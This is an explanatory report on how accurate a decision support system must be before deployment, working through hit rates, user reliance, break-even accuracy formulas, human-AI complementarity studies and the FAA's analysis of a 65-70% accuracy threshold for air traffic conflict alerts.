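# Design requirements for decision support systems: accuracy, users and time before deployment

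## What a decision support system is and how its accuracy is counted

A decision support system is software that gives information, alerts or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Some hospital systems warn doctors about drugs that interact badly. Military staffs use others to turn sensor data into a picture of where forces are. Such software has been in use since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early versions relied on intricate decision trees, but developers increasingly train these systems on data instead of writing the rules by hand.

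Before a decision support system is put to use, someone has to decide how accurate it must be, who will use it, and how long those users will have to check its output. These requirements depend on one another because most of the harm from a wrong output passes through the person who receives it. An error that person catches takes a few minutes to deal with, while one they miss becomes a wrong decision. Working out how much accuracy is enough therefore requires terms for both the system's errors and what people do with them.

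### Four kinds of output

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) defines a decision support tool as any system that supports the process of deciding, whether or not it supplies the answer. In practice, the output is organised information, an alert, a recommendation, or a ranked set of options. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives medical examples of all four.

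Organised information is the most modest kind of output. Examples include a summary of a patient's records at discharge and the output of software that Wood and colleagues describe, which builds one coherent operational picture from scattered raw intelligence. This kind of output doesn't include a recommendation. It can still mislead by leaving something out or getting a detail wrong, but these errors are hard to count because a summary is rarely just right or wrong.

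An alert notifies the user that some condition holds, such as that a patient is allergic to a drug or that a colleague has already ordered a test. The American software company Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation platform, which merges data from satellites, radars and other sensors, can notify operators automatically when rules they have set are met. Silence is also an output of an alerting system. Users tend to take it to mean that all is well, which can be as wrong as any alert.

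A recommendation is a single proposed answer. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics to name a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

A ranked list of options leaves more of the decision to the user. The software might list treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in order of priority. In military planning, the options are courses of action, meaning candidate plans that a staff compares before the commander chooses one. To score a ranked list, evaluators must also decide whether the right answer has to be first or can be anywhere on the list. If the best treatment is third on a list of five, a doctor who reads the whole list can make good use of it, but a doctor who reads only the first entry gets the wrong answer.

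### Who decides, and what deployment means

A person makes the decision with all four outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares several ways of measuring how people use advice from AI, all of which assume that the human stays in control and answers for the final choice. Schuler's (2024) dissertation on how people work with fallible alarms, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, draws the boundary of decision support using a four-stage scale that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000. At the first stage, software gathers data. At the second, it analyses the data and offers a diagnosis, which the operator weighs against their own knowledge before deciding. At the third, the software selects the action, and at the fourth it carries the action out. A ranked list of plans comes close to the third stage, but it remains support as long as a person chooses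 the plan.

The FDA defines the same boundary by purpose. Supporting software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a health care decision, but it may not replace or direct the professional's judgement. This definition describes what the maker intends. It can't determine how the software is used on a ward, where a doctor may accept every recommendation without reading it and still formally be the one who decides.

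Deployment means putting a particular system to use with particular people, on a particular task and under particular conditions. Wood and colleagues separate the system from its deployment because the system alone is rarely enough to judge whether its use is permissible, and the context and limits of use usually matter far more. Accuracy can also depend on the deployment. The same program on a specialist's workstation and on a trainee's phone makes two deployments, and an accuracy figure from the first may not hold in the second.

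### One hundred cases

Schuler's table of 100 cases contains everything needed to count a system's errors. The cases are abstract, so suppose they are used cars. Software reads each car's photographs and service record and flags the cars that probably have a hidden fault. A mechanic then takes all 100 apart. The mechanic's findings are the ground truth, the correct answers used to score the software's output.

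| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the car | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Software is silent | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- The hit rate is the share of real faults that the system flags: 32 / (32 + 8) = 0.80.
- The false alarm rate is the share of sound cars that it flags by mistake: 24 / (24 + 36) = 0.40.
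- The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: 32 / (32 + 24) = 0.57.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the output is correct: (32 + 36) / 100 = 0.68.

In Schuler's calculation of the last figure, the numerator is misprinted as 32 + 24, which would give 0.56. His stated result, 0.68, is correct. He calls this measure the overall success likelihood, but it is called reliability in much of the literature on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

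The hit rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the 32 hits as their numerator. The hit rate is the share of faulty cars that get a flag, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged cars that have a fault. A buyer looking at a flagged car needs the positive predictive value, because she knows that the car was flagged but not whether it has a fault. The software's maker can truthfully advertise that it finds 80% of hidden faults even though 24 of its 56 flags, or 43%, are wrong. For cars without a flag, the corresponding measure is the negative predictive value, the share that have no fault. Here it is 36 / 44 = 0.82, so nearly one in five of the cars that the software passes has a fault.

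Accuracy alone does not show what kinds of errors a program makes. A program that never flagged anything would be right about all 60 sound cars and have an accuracy of 0.60, only 0.08 below the software in the table, but it would find no faults. A program that flags fewer cars than the software in the table, with 16 hits, 8 false alarms, 24 misses and 52 correct rejections, has the same accuracy of 0.68. Its hit rate is 0.40, half that of the software in the table, but its positive predictive value is higher, at 0.67. Which of the two is better depends on whether a missed fault is worse than an unnecessary inspection, which accuracy does not measure.

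The measures also depend on the base rate, the proportion of all cases in which the event occurs, which here is 40 in 100. Schuler points out that real hazards are typically rare and that experimenters make them more frequent in the laboratory. If faults were rarer, the positive predictive value would fall even if the hit rate and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind the table, separates two properties of a detector that the rates mix together. One is sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well the detector tells faults from sound cars. The other is response bias, written c, which measures how readily it raises a flag. Both come from the two rates. If z stands for the point on a standard normal curve below which a given share of the curve lies, then

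d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.1

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.84 − 0.25) ≈ −0.3

A d′ of 0 is guesswork, and on Schuler's account a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect, so this software is a fairly weak detector. Its negative c means it leans towards flagging. A developer can change c by moving the threshold for a flag, which gives either more hits and more false alarms or fewer of both. Raising d′ requires better data or a better algorithm. If developers are required only to raise the hit rate, with no limit on false alarms, they can do so just by moving the threshold, which may make the system worse to use.

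Measuring accuracy requires a ground truth, and some decisions don't have one. A mechanic can establish whether a gearbox is cracked, but it is harder to establish whether a price was fair. For a military plan there may be no correct answer, because nobody carries out the plans that the commander rejected.

### What people do with the output

A person relies on a system when they accept its advice. A buyer who decides against a car because the software flagged it has relied on the flag. Raees and Papangelis distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can think poorly of the software and still follow it because no mechanic is available that week. In the narrower sense used in research on alarms, including Schuler's, "reliance" means holding back when the system is silent, and acting on an alarm is called "compliance". The broader sense is more useful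 for recommendations and ranked lists, where silence is not normally an output.

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice. A buyer overrelies when she turns down one of the 24 sound cars that were flagged, or when she buys one of the eight faulty cars because it was not flagged. The FDA calls the first an error of commission (following incorrect advice) and the second an error of omission (failing to act for lack of a prompt). Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a buyer ignores a justified flag because he likes the seller.

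Counting is less straightforward when the user already had an opinion. Suppose a buyer thought a faulty car was sound, the software gave no warning, and she bought it. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts this as overreliance, because both the advice and the final decision were wrong. A newer approach from Schemmer and colleagues counts only cases where the user's initial judgement differed from the software's output, so it leaves this one out because the two merely coincided. Investigators using this approach have to record what people would decide before showing them the advice, and many working systems give no opportunity to do so.

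Discrimination is the user's ability to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. For example, a car buyer who knows engines shows it when she heeds a warning about a real oil leak and dismisses one caused by a reflection in a photograph. Discrimination differs from accepting more advice. Team accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions that people make with the system's help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on used-car pricing, notes that a gain in team accuracy can come from adopting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart, and that the total doesn't show which.

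In the 100-car example, the software is right about 68 cars and wrong about 32. One buyer accepts every output and makes 68 correct decisions. Another accepts 52 of the 68 correct outputs and rejects 16 of the 32 wrong ones. Because the only possible answers are "fault" and "no fault", rejecting a wrong output gives a correct decision, so the second buyer also makes 52 + 16 = 68 correct decisions. But only the second buyer shows any discrimination, accepting 76% of the correct outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, while the first accepts 100% of both. If an update made the software less accurate, each additional wrong output would give the first buyer another wrong decision, while the second buyer would have some protection.

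An explanation is anything shown with an output to let the user see why it was given or check whether it is right. A circle around an oil stain in the photograph would be one. An explanation can serve the first purpose without serving the second. A list of the factors that weighed most in the software's calculation accounts for the flag, but the buyer may have no way to tell whether those factors were sound. She can check the circled stain by going to look at it. Miller illustrates a related contrast with two imaginary friends. Bluster always says which decision is right, confident or not, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explanations in current systems resemble Bluster's, and he would rather have tools that supply evidence about each option without recommending one. His proposal is for decisions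 that allow time to explore the options, so it doesn't apply to someone who has seconds.

### Three questions before use

Whoever deploys a decision support system must first establish how accurate it has to be, who will use it, and how much time they will have to check its advice. The software in the table may be adequate for a dealer who employs a mechanic and has a week to decide. The mechanic rules out most of the 24 false alarms and, if the dealer also has him inspect the cars the software didn't flag, finds most of the eight misses. If a first-time buyer at an auction gets the same output with half a minute left to bid, nearly all 32 errors can turn into wrong decisions. The buyer's decision is time-critical, meaning that it must be made before the user can fully check the advice.

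A decision support system's required accuracy, its users and the time they have to check its output have to be considered together. An accuracy requirement means little until we know who will do the checking, because the break-even accuracy, at which people decide exactly as well with the system as without it, depends on how good they are unaided and how well they spot its mistakes. Time matters too, because an expert with no time to check can't apply what she knows. How long checking takes depends on how many errors there are and whether the user knows where to look for them.

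## How the system's accuracy and the user's judgement combine

A system can be more accurate than the person who uses it and still make that person's decisions worse. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) showed this with a short probability calculation in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*. The paper dates from a 1989 conference, but the calculation does not depend on how the software produces its advice.

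### A good system and a worse result

Suppose the system is right in 70% of cases and its user, working alone, is right in 60%. She knows that it makes mistakes, so she considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. Considering the advice leaves her less time to solve the problem herself, so when she rejects a recommendation she is right only 40% of the time. Over 100 decisions, she accepts 50 recommendations, 35 of them correct, and gets 20 of the other 50 right. That makes 55 correct decisions, compared with 60 if she had ignored the system and 70 if she had always followed it.

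Her choice of what to accept is no better than chance, since 70% of both the advice she accepts and the advice she rejects is correct. Team accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the system's 70% and her 40% after a rejection, so it can't exceed 70% however much advice she accepts. Lost time also lowers team accuracy, because it reduces her accuracy after a rejection from 60% to 40%. Without that reduction, she would make 65 correct decisions, which is better than working alone but still worse than always following the system.

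Lehner and colleagues expected readers to doubt their example, in which a user rejects half the advice of a system with a better record than the user's own. They think people would do this, because people are unlikely to hand a decision over to an algorithm they know to be fallible. A more serious doubt is whether the user would choose blindly which advice to reject. Lehner and colleagues answer that a user who could pick out wrong advice before working on the problem would be outperforming the more accurate problem solver. That goes too far, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a mechanic who looks under the car has evidence that the software never had. Still, anyone who counts on users to tell good advice from bad should have some evidence that they can.

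### What discrimination adds

Lehner and colleagues next give the user some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. She accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, and the other figures stay the same. Out of 100 recommendations, she accepts 49 correct ones. She rejects 21 correct and 21 wrong ones and solves 40% of those 42 problems herself, which adds 16.8. Team accuracy is 65.8%, which is above the 60% she achieves alone but below the system's 70%. (The paper gives .66 for this case at one point and .68 at another, but its equation yields .658.) She also accepts more advice than before, 58 recommendations instead of 50. Accepting 58 at random would have given a team accuracy of only 57.4%, so most of the gain comes from her ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

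A less accurate system can give a better result if its user is good at spotting its errors. When the system is right 55% of the time and the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice, the two together are right 67.9% of the time, more often than either alone.

The user and the system together can also be more accurate than either alone if the user can judge her own limits, even if she doesn't know where the system goes wrong. In another case, she predicts whether she can solve the problem herself before looking at the advice, and her prediction is right 70% of the time. If she expects to succeed, she ignores the system, and otherwise she accepts its recommendation. With the original accuracies of 60% and 70%, this gives a combined accuracy of 74.2%, assuming that deciding whether to consult the system takes no time and that the system's errors are unrelated to hers.

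The user's and the system's errors are often related, because people and software draw on the same knowledge. Lehner and colleagues illustrate this with a system that solves every problem the user would have solved alone, plus some others. They report that this overlap lowers team accuracy from 68% to 67% for a user who accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, and they call the effect small. But the 68% is a misprint, and the 67% leaves out the time lost on rejected advice. When both figures treat that time the same way, team accuracy falls from 74.2% to 67% if rejecting advice takes no time, and from 65.8% to 61% if it does take time.

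The loss is larger than the paper estimated because this user is never right when the system is wrong. If her errors and the system's were independent, at least one of them would be right in 88% of cases. Here the figure is 70%, the system's own accuracy, so she cannot improve on the system and can only lower accuracy by rejecting correct advice. The paper concludes that building systems to imitate human experts may be a mistake, and the corrected figures strengthen that case.

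### The break-even accuracy

Lehner and colleagues don't calculate a break-even accuracy, but it follows from their equation. Let q be the system's accuracy, u the user's unaided accuracy, r her accuracy after rejecting advice, and a and b the shares of correct and wrong advice that she accepts. Then

team accuracy = aq + r[(1 − a)q + (1 − b)(1 − q)]

The first term counts the correct advice she accepts. The second counts the problems she solves after rejecting advice. Setting team accuracy equal to u and solving for q gives the break-even accuracy:

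q* = (u − r(1 − b)) / (a − r(a − b))

A system that passes this test may still be more accurate alone than with its user. Setting team accuracy equal to q gives the threshold r(1 − b) / (1 − a + r(a − b)), above which the user should accept every recommendation. The table gives both thresholds for a user who is right 60% of the time unaided. These values are calculated from the paper's equation and are not reported in the paper.

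| Correct / wrong advice accepted | Accuracy after rejecting advice | Break-even accuracy | Accepting everything is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 70% / 30% | 40% | 59% | 61% |
| 90% / 10% | 40% | 41% | 86% |
| 50% / 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% / 30% | 60% | 39% | 78% |

A user who is right 60% of the time, has no discrimination (she accepts half of the advice at random) and loses time on the advice she rejects needs a system that is right 80% of the time to do as well as she did without it. With moderate discrimination, she needs a system that is right 59% of the time, about as often as she is. With strong discrimination, she needs only 41%, so a system that is wrong more often than right can still help, because she rejects nearly all of its wrong advice and accepts nearly all of its right advice. If rejecting advice takes no time, the user with no discrimination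 breaks even with a system that is right 60% of the time.

The user and system together outperform either one alone only when the system's accuracy lies between the two thresholds. For the user with moderate discrimination who loses time, that range is 59% to 61%, which is too narrow for any developer to aim for. If she has enough time that a rejection carries no penalty, the range widens to between 39% and 78%. For a user with no discrimination, there is no such range.

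The formula also helps decide where to spend money. In these examples, each extra point of system accuracy adds between 0.5 and 0.6 of a point to team accuracy when rejections take time. Raising system accuracy from 70% to 80% would raise team accuracy with the moderately discriminating user from 65.8% to 71.2%. Leaving the system at 70% and training her to accept 90% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice would raise team accuracy to 76.6%. Such training may be impossible or expensive, but designers would not consider it if the specification covered only the software. Because team accuracy depends on the user's judgement, a break-even point measured in an experiment with one group of users may not hold for another.

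### Yes/no decisions

So far we have assumed that a user who rejects advice starts again and could arrive at any answer, including the one she rejected. In a yes/no decision, as with the used cars, rejecting the advice means choosing the other answer. In Lehner and colleagues' equation, her accuracy after a rejection is then 100% if the advice was wrong and 0% if it was correct.

For decisions of this kind, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that team accuracy equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of all cases in which the user overrides wrong advice, minus the share in which she overrides correct advice. The proportion of advice she accepts therefore limits team accuracy but does not determine it. For example, a system might be right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user might accept 90 of its outputs. She makes 90 correct decisions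 if her ten overrides are all of wrong outputs, 70 if they are all of correct ones, and 74 on average if she chooses them at random.

A user who overrides the system too often can't improve on its accuracy. If 20 outputs in 100 are wrong and she overrides more than 40, she overrides more correct outputs than wrong ones, even if she catches every error. To have any chance of beating this system, she has to accept more than 60% of its advice, or more than 80% if the system is right 90% of the time. In general, the acceptance rate must exceed twice the system's accuracy minus 100%. The user of a very accurate system can therefore override little of its advice if she is to improve on it, and she will easily override too much if she hasn't learned how accurate it is.

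Evaluators need to measure both acceptance and accuracy, because the two can change independently. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is 70% accurate, whose users accept half of its advice at random and so decide correctly half the time. They then consider two explanations that could be added to it, either of which would raise team accuracy to 60%. One cuts acceptance to 30%, and users accept only correct advice. The other raises acceptance to 90%, but users override only correct advice and so catch none of the system's errors.

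People can do about as well with a system's advice as if they had chosen at random which advice to accept. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Liu and colleagues with a system that was about 67% accurate. Participants shown fixed explanations accepted 86% of its advice and were correct 61.5% of the time. They overrode wrong advice in 4.1% of all cases and correct advice in 10.0%. Accepting advice at random at the same rate would have made them correct about 62.5% of the time. In an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and others, with a system that was 57.1% accurate, participants without explanations accepted only 59.6% of the advice. They were correct 59.5% of the time, slightly more often than the system, because they overrode wrong advice a little more often than correct advice.

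The framework summarises the user's contribution in a score called Q, which runs from 0 for the worst team accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend it for comparing studies that used different systems because, they say, it doesn't depend on system accuracy. However, their formula contains system accuracy, and the score for random choice varies. Random choice scores 0.2 with the 80% system and 90% acceptance, but 0.5 in their example of the two explanations. A Q of 0.4 would therefore show better discrimination than random choice in the first case and worse in the second.

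A user can also outperform the system by luck, which can be mistaken for skill. A user who accepts seven of ten outputs at random from a 70% accurate system has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the system. In 100 cases with a 60% accurate system and 95% acceptance, the chance is still about 31%, because the user overrides only five outputs and needs just three of those overrides to be correct.

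### When a person and a model together beat both

It is fairly easy for people using a decision support system to do better than unaided people. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this happens in many studies because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could have gained just by following it every time. The paper then asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, anyone should involve a person in such a decision. A more demanding standard is complementarity, where the person and the system together are more accurate than either alone. This seems to be uncommon. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone (a standardised difference of −0.23).

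The conditions for complementarity are clearest when a statistical model combines the answers, because a person combining them would bring their own doubts and habits. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and say how confident they were. Five image-recognition networks, each trained to several levels, classified the same photographs. The researchers combined the answers in pairs: two people, two networks, or one of each. They counted complementarity only where the mixed pair did better than both the two-person pair and the two-network pair.

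In their theory the accuracy of a pair rises with the strength of its combined signal, S. If h and m measure how clearly the person's and the network's scores separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then

S² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally good members this reduces to S² = 2h² / (1 + ρ), so a partner that tends to make errors on the same pictures adds less. Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of around 0.7 between two people and between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. By the formula, a second equally good member strengthens the signal by about 8% at a correlation of 0.7 and about 20% at 0.4. A network that is less accurate than a person can therefore be more useful to her than a second person.

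Steyvers and colleagues found complementarity only in a fairly narrow band where the person and the network performed at similar levels. With the correlations they used for that prediction, the formula shows that the person's signal must be at least 72% as strong as the network's, or two networks do better, and the network's must be at least 79% as strong as the person's, or two people do better. If the person's scores and the network's were uncorrelated, those limits would fall to 41% and 48%. A developer who wants the system to help an expert can therefore make it more accurate or make its errors less like the expert's, and it may be worth giving up some accuracy to make the errors less alike.

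Confidence matters too, because it shows which member to believe when they disagree. On the most distorted photographs, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only their answers. Adding both members' confidence and a correction for their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%. Information about confidence also helps people who take advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI adviser was 66% accurate, but some advisers' confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants who had one of those advisers were more likely to beat both their own initial accuracy and the AI's.

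Steyvers and colleagues' model learned how to weigh the two members from photographs whose correct labels it already had. The user of a new system has no such record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what she can safely do with numerical forecasts when she doesn't know how good the system is. If she knew, any information that wasn't redundant would help her. If she doesn't, she can be sure of gaining from the forecasts only when

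γ < δn

Here γ is the most that the user's errors and the system's might vary together, δ is the least that the system's forecasts might vary with the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the user's own forecasts that is noise. When the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or less, and a small adjustment towards the system's forecast is certain to help on average, provided the system's forecasts track the truth at least a little. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, the adjustment is certain to help only if the system's forecasts track the truth more closely or the user's forecasts are noisier. A good forecaster has a small n, so she can be certain of a benefit only if her errors overlap little with the system's. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and large language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social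 science questions. Prompts that asked the model to look for what others had missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

Even a user who knows how good the system is may count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor may see a worrying test result and then treat an AI recommendation based on that result as independent confirmation. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of advice is the value of the information it adds minus a penalty for using it badly. If the doctor and the AI share little evidence, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, the AI does harm until it is capable enough, so double-counting is another reason a system may have a break-even accuracy. With high overlap, the doctor is better off without advice until the AI is good enough to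 decide alone. These results are theoretical and don't establish how much overlap a particular hospital system has.

### Where the assumptions give way

Lehner and colleagues treat every answer as right or wrong, and they argue that grading answers as better or worse would change little. That is plausible for the direction of the effects. But *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can settle on one that neither proposed at the start. For example, a doctor might suspect pneumonia, order a scan because the system suggests heart failure, and find a blood clot in the lung. In such cases the pair can be right even though both were initially wrong, so their accuracy can exceed the 88% calculated earlier, which is the chance that at least one of them was initially right.

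The assumption of fixed acceptance rates is harder to defend, because the break-even formula holds a and b constant while the system improves, but people adjust to the system they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and others in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI. In the earlier example, the user accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong advice from a 70% accurate system, for a team accuracy of 76.6%. Suppose an update raises the system's accuracy to 80%, and she becomes less vigilant and accepts 90% of all advice, right or wrong. Team accuracy falls to 76%, despite the ten-point improvement in the system. Amin and colleagues cite an experimental study by Bansal and others which found that updates of this kind can lower team performance.

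Advice can also change the user's own judgement, which the formula takes as given. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring people's accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. For example, a user working with an 80% accurate system might be right 60% of the time on both kinds of case without its help. With its help, she might be right 65% of the time where the system is right and 40% of the time where it is wrong. Her overall accuracy would still be 60%, so a before-and-after test of overall accuracy would find no effect. The paper treats such a shift as a loss because her judgement has become a less useful check on the system.

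Finally, the 40% accuracy after a rejection assumes that the user learns nothing from advice she turns down. She may well learn something, for instance from the evidence that comes with it. If that raised her accuracy after a rejection to 70%, above her unaided 60%, then even a user who accepts half the advice at random would break even with a system that is right only 50% of the time. Lehner and colleagues reply that the improvement comes from the evidence, which the software could have shown without recommending anything. That is a fair argument for a different design, but it doesn't change the break-even accuracy of a system that offers both. Whether the user's accuracy after a rejection (r) is above or below her unaided accuracy (u) depends largely on how much time she has left after rejecting the advice, so experiments with time limits matter for setting an accuracy requirement.

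## The accuracy at which advice starts to help in experiments

To calculate a break-even accuracy, a buyer needs to know how well users perform without the system and how well they tell its good advice from its bad. Few buyers know either. Human factors research seems to offer a shortcut, a single threshold of 70% accuracy, below which an automated aid is more likely to harm its users' performance than to improve it.

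### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon (2007) derived the figure in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a review of earlier experiments. They included an experiment only if people did the task both without an aid and with an imperfect one, and if they could calculate from the published details how often the aid was right. The users also had to know that the aid could be wrong and have access to all the raw data it used. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, count 16 such studies in the review, with 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance.

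Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. Where a study tested several levels of accuracy, a comparison could also score 2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with an 80% accurate aid than alone, and worse still with a 60% accurate one, the two comparisons scored −1 and −2.

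They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' accuracy. The line crossed zero at an accuracy of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Accuracy mattered more when users had a heavy workload, which suggests that busy people rely on an aid to protect their performance on other tasks.

The method's weak point is its scoring. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as on how much the aid changed their performance, so a trivial benefit in a large experiment scores 1, while a large benefit in a small experiment can score 0. The reported threshold also varies. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which shares an author with the review, cites it but puts the threshold at around 75%. It adds that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better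 to ignore it.

### The FAA's stricter analysis

The FAA wanted a minimum accuracy for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, so Rein and colleagues redid the review with stricter rules. They dropped studies whose unaided condition was not really comparable and studies that averaged results across several levels of accuracy. They kept nine of the original studies and added three, for a total of 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

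They also replaced the scores with effect sizes. Their measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between average aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation of performance. By convention a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large, and a negative d means that people did better without the aid. The line they fitted was

d = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

The fitted line predicts a d of about −0.4 for an aid that is right 60% of the time, 0.3 at 70% and 1.0 at 80%, and it crosses zero at 65%. This is close to the first estimate, but accuracy explained only 24% of the variation in effect sizes. Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from the 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each, to see how much the crossing depended on which comparisons they happened to have. The 95% interval for the crossing ran from 39% to 72% accuracy. At the bottom of that range, an aid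 for yes/no decisions would do worse than a coin toss if both answers were equally common. The interval may also be too narrow, because the resampling treated comparisons from the same study as independent.

Some of the comparisons they list show how much the results varied.

| Task | Participants | System accuracy | Effect of the aid (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight | Students | 60% | −2.37 to 0.37 |
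| Drone operation | Pilots and students | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Artificial visual search | Not known | 67% | 2.89 to 3.23 |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 67% | 0.07 |
| Artificial visual search | Students | 75% | 1.02 to 1.84 |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 75% | 0.49 |
| Drone operation | Pilots and students | 80% | −0.33 to −0.02 |
| Aircraft flight | Students | 88% | 0.00 |
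| Artificial detection | Students | 95% | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Artificial visual search | Students | 95% | 5.78 to 6.46 |

An aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved visual search but made almost no difference to certified controllers. Drone operators did slightly worse with an 80% accurate aid than with none. All nine negative effects among the 34 comparisons come from two studies, which the same research group ran with similar tasks. Without those two studies, it would be impossible to estimate the accuracy at which advice goes from harmful to helpful, because the other ten found no harm.

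One of the two studies also shows that aids with the same accuracy can have very different effects. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students two versions of an aid for a flight task, both right 60% of the time. One version caught every event but raised a false alarm on 80% of the non-events, and its effect sizes were −2.23 and −2.37. The other never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of the events, and its effect sizes were −1.01 and 0.37.

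Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses do more damage than false alarms. Their student pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while watching for other aircraft on a traffic display, with an alert that was right 75% of the time. The alert made as many misses as false alarms in one experiment and four false alarms for every miss in another, which raised the false alarm rate from 29% to 47%. The pilots were less ready to act on the second alert, yet they detected conflicts more accurately and steered better. A false alarm rate of 47% may be tolerable when one of 80% isn't, but two experiments with different tasks can't establish that.

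Rein and colleagues also looked for a threshold in the other measures and found no reliable one. Neither the hit rate nor the positive predictive value had a statistically reliable relation to the benefit of an aid. For the false alarm rate, a weak negative relation became a weak positive one when they removed four influential comparisons. These measures may still matter to users. Schuler's meta-analysis of operator behavior found that operators more often act on alarms without checking them as the positive predictive value rises, and that they check more when the automation performs worse. With so few comparable studies, the FAA's analysis could easily have missed a real effect on performance.

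### The conflict probe

Software called Conflict Probe prompted the FAA's analysis. It uses the speed, heading and flight plans of aircraft to predict, up to 20 minutes ahead, which of them will come too close together. At the time, it displayed its warnings only to the controller who handles flight data, and the FAA was considering showing them to the radar controller as well. Controllers generally thought the software gave too many false alerts, so the agency worried that showing the warnings to more controllers would distract them.

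FAA engineers had already tested the probe on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers prevent them, so the engineers shifted the flight times to create some. They counted a pair of aircraft as a conflict if they came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same moment. They scored the probe on about 17,000 encounters, which were pairs that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet. Outright misses were so rare that the engineers also counted alerts that came too late as misses.

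Rein and colleagues took the best result on each measure from any modified version of the probe, a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 3.5%. With all encounters counted, these rates gave an accuracy of 96.4%, far above the 65% criterion and its entire confidence interval. But most of the correct outputs were correct rejections, in which the probe gave no alert about aircraft that were never going to be close. These don't help a controller, who gives no thought to two aircraft 24 miles apart. When Rein and colleagues left out all correct rejections, accuracy fell to 19.2%, below the entire interval.

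The reason is that conflicts are rare. The published rates imply a base rate of roughly 92 conflicts in 10,000 encounters. The probe would catch 84 of them in time, miss 8, raise about 347 false alarms and correctly give no warning in the other 9,561 encounters. It is right in 9,645 of 10,000 cases if these correct non-alerts are counted, but in 84 of 439 if they are excluded. Counting 6% of them would raise its accuracy to 65%. If all of them were counted, a program that never gave a warning would be about 99% accurate, and so more accurate than the probe.

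Both ways of counting are arithmetically correct, but the right number lies somewhere between them and depends on which pairs of aircraft a controller would want to think about. Rein and colleagues concluded that a correct output should raise the accuracy figure only to the extent that it gives the controller information, and that controllers would have to help decide which encounters to include. The 65% threshold has the same ambiguity. Some of the experiments behind it reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of events, so the threshold mixes two different measures.

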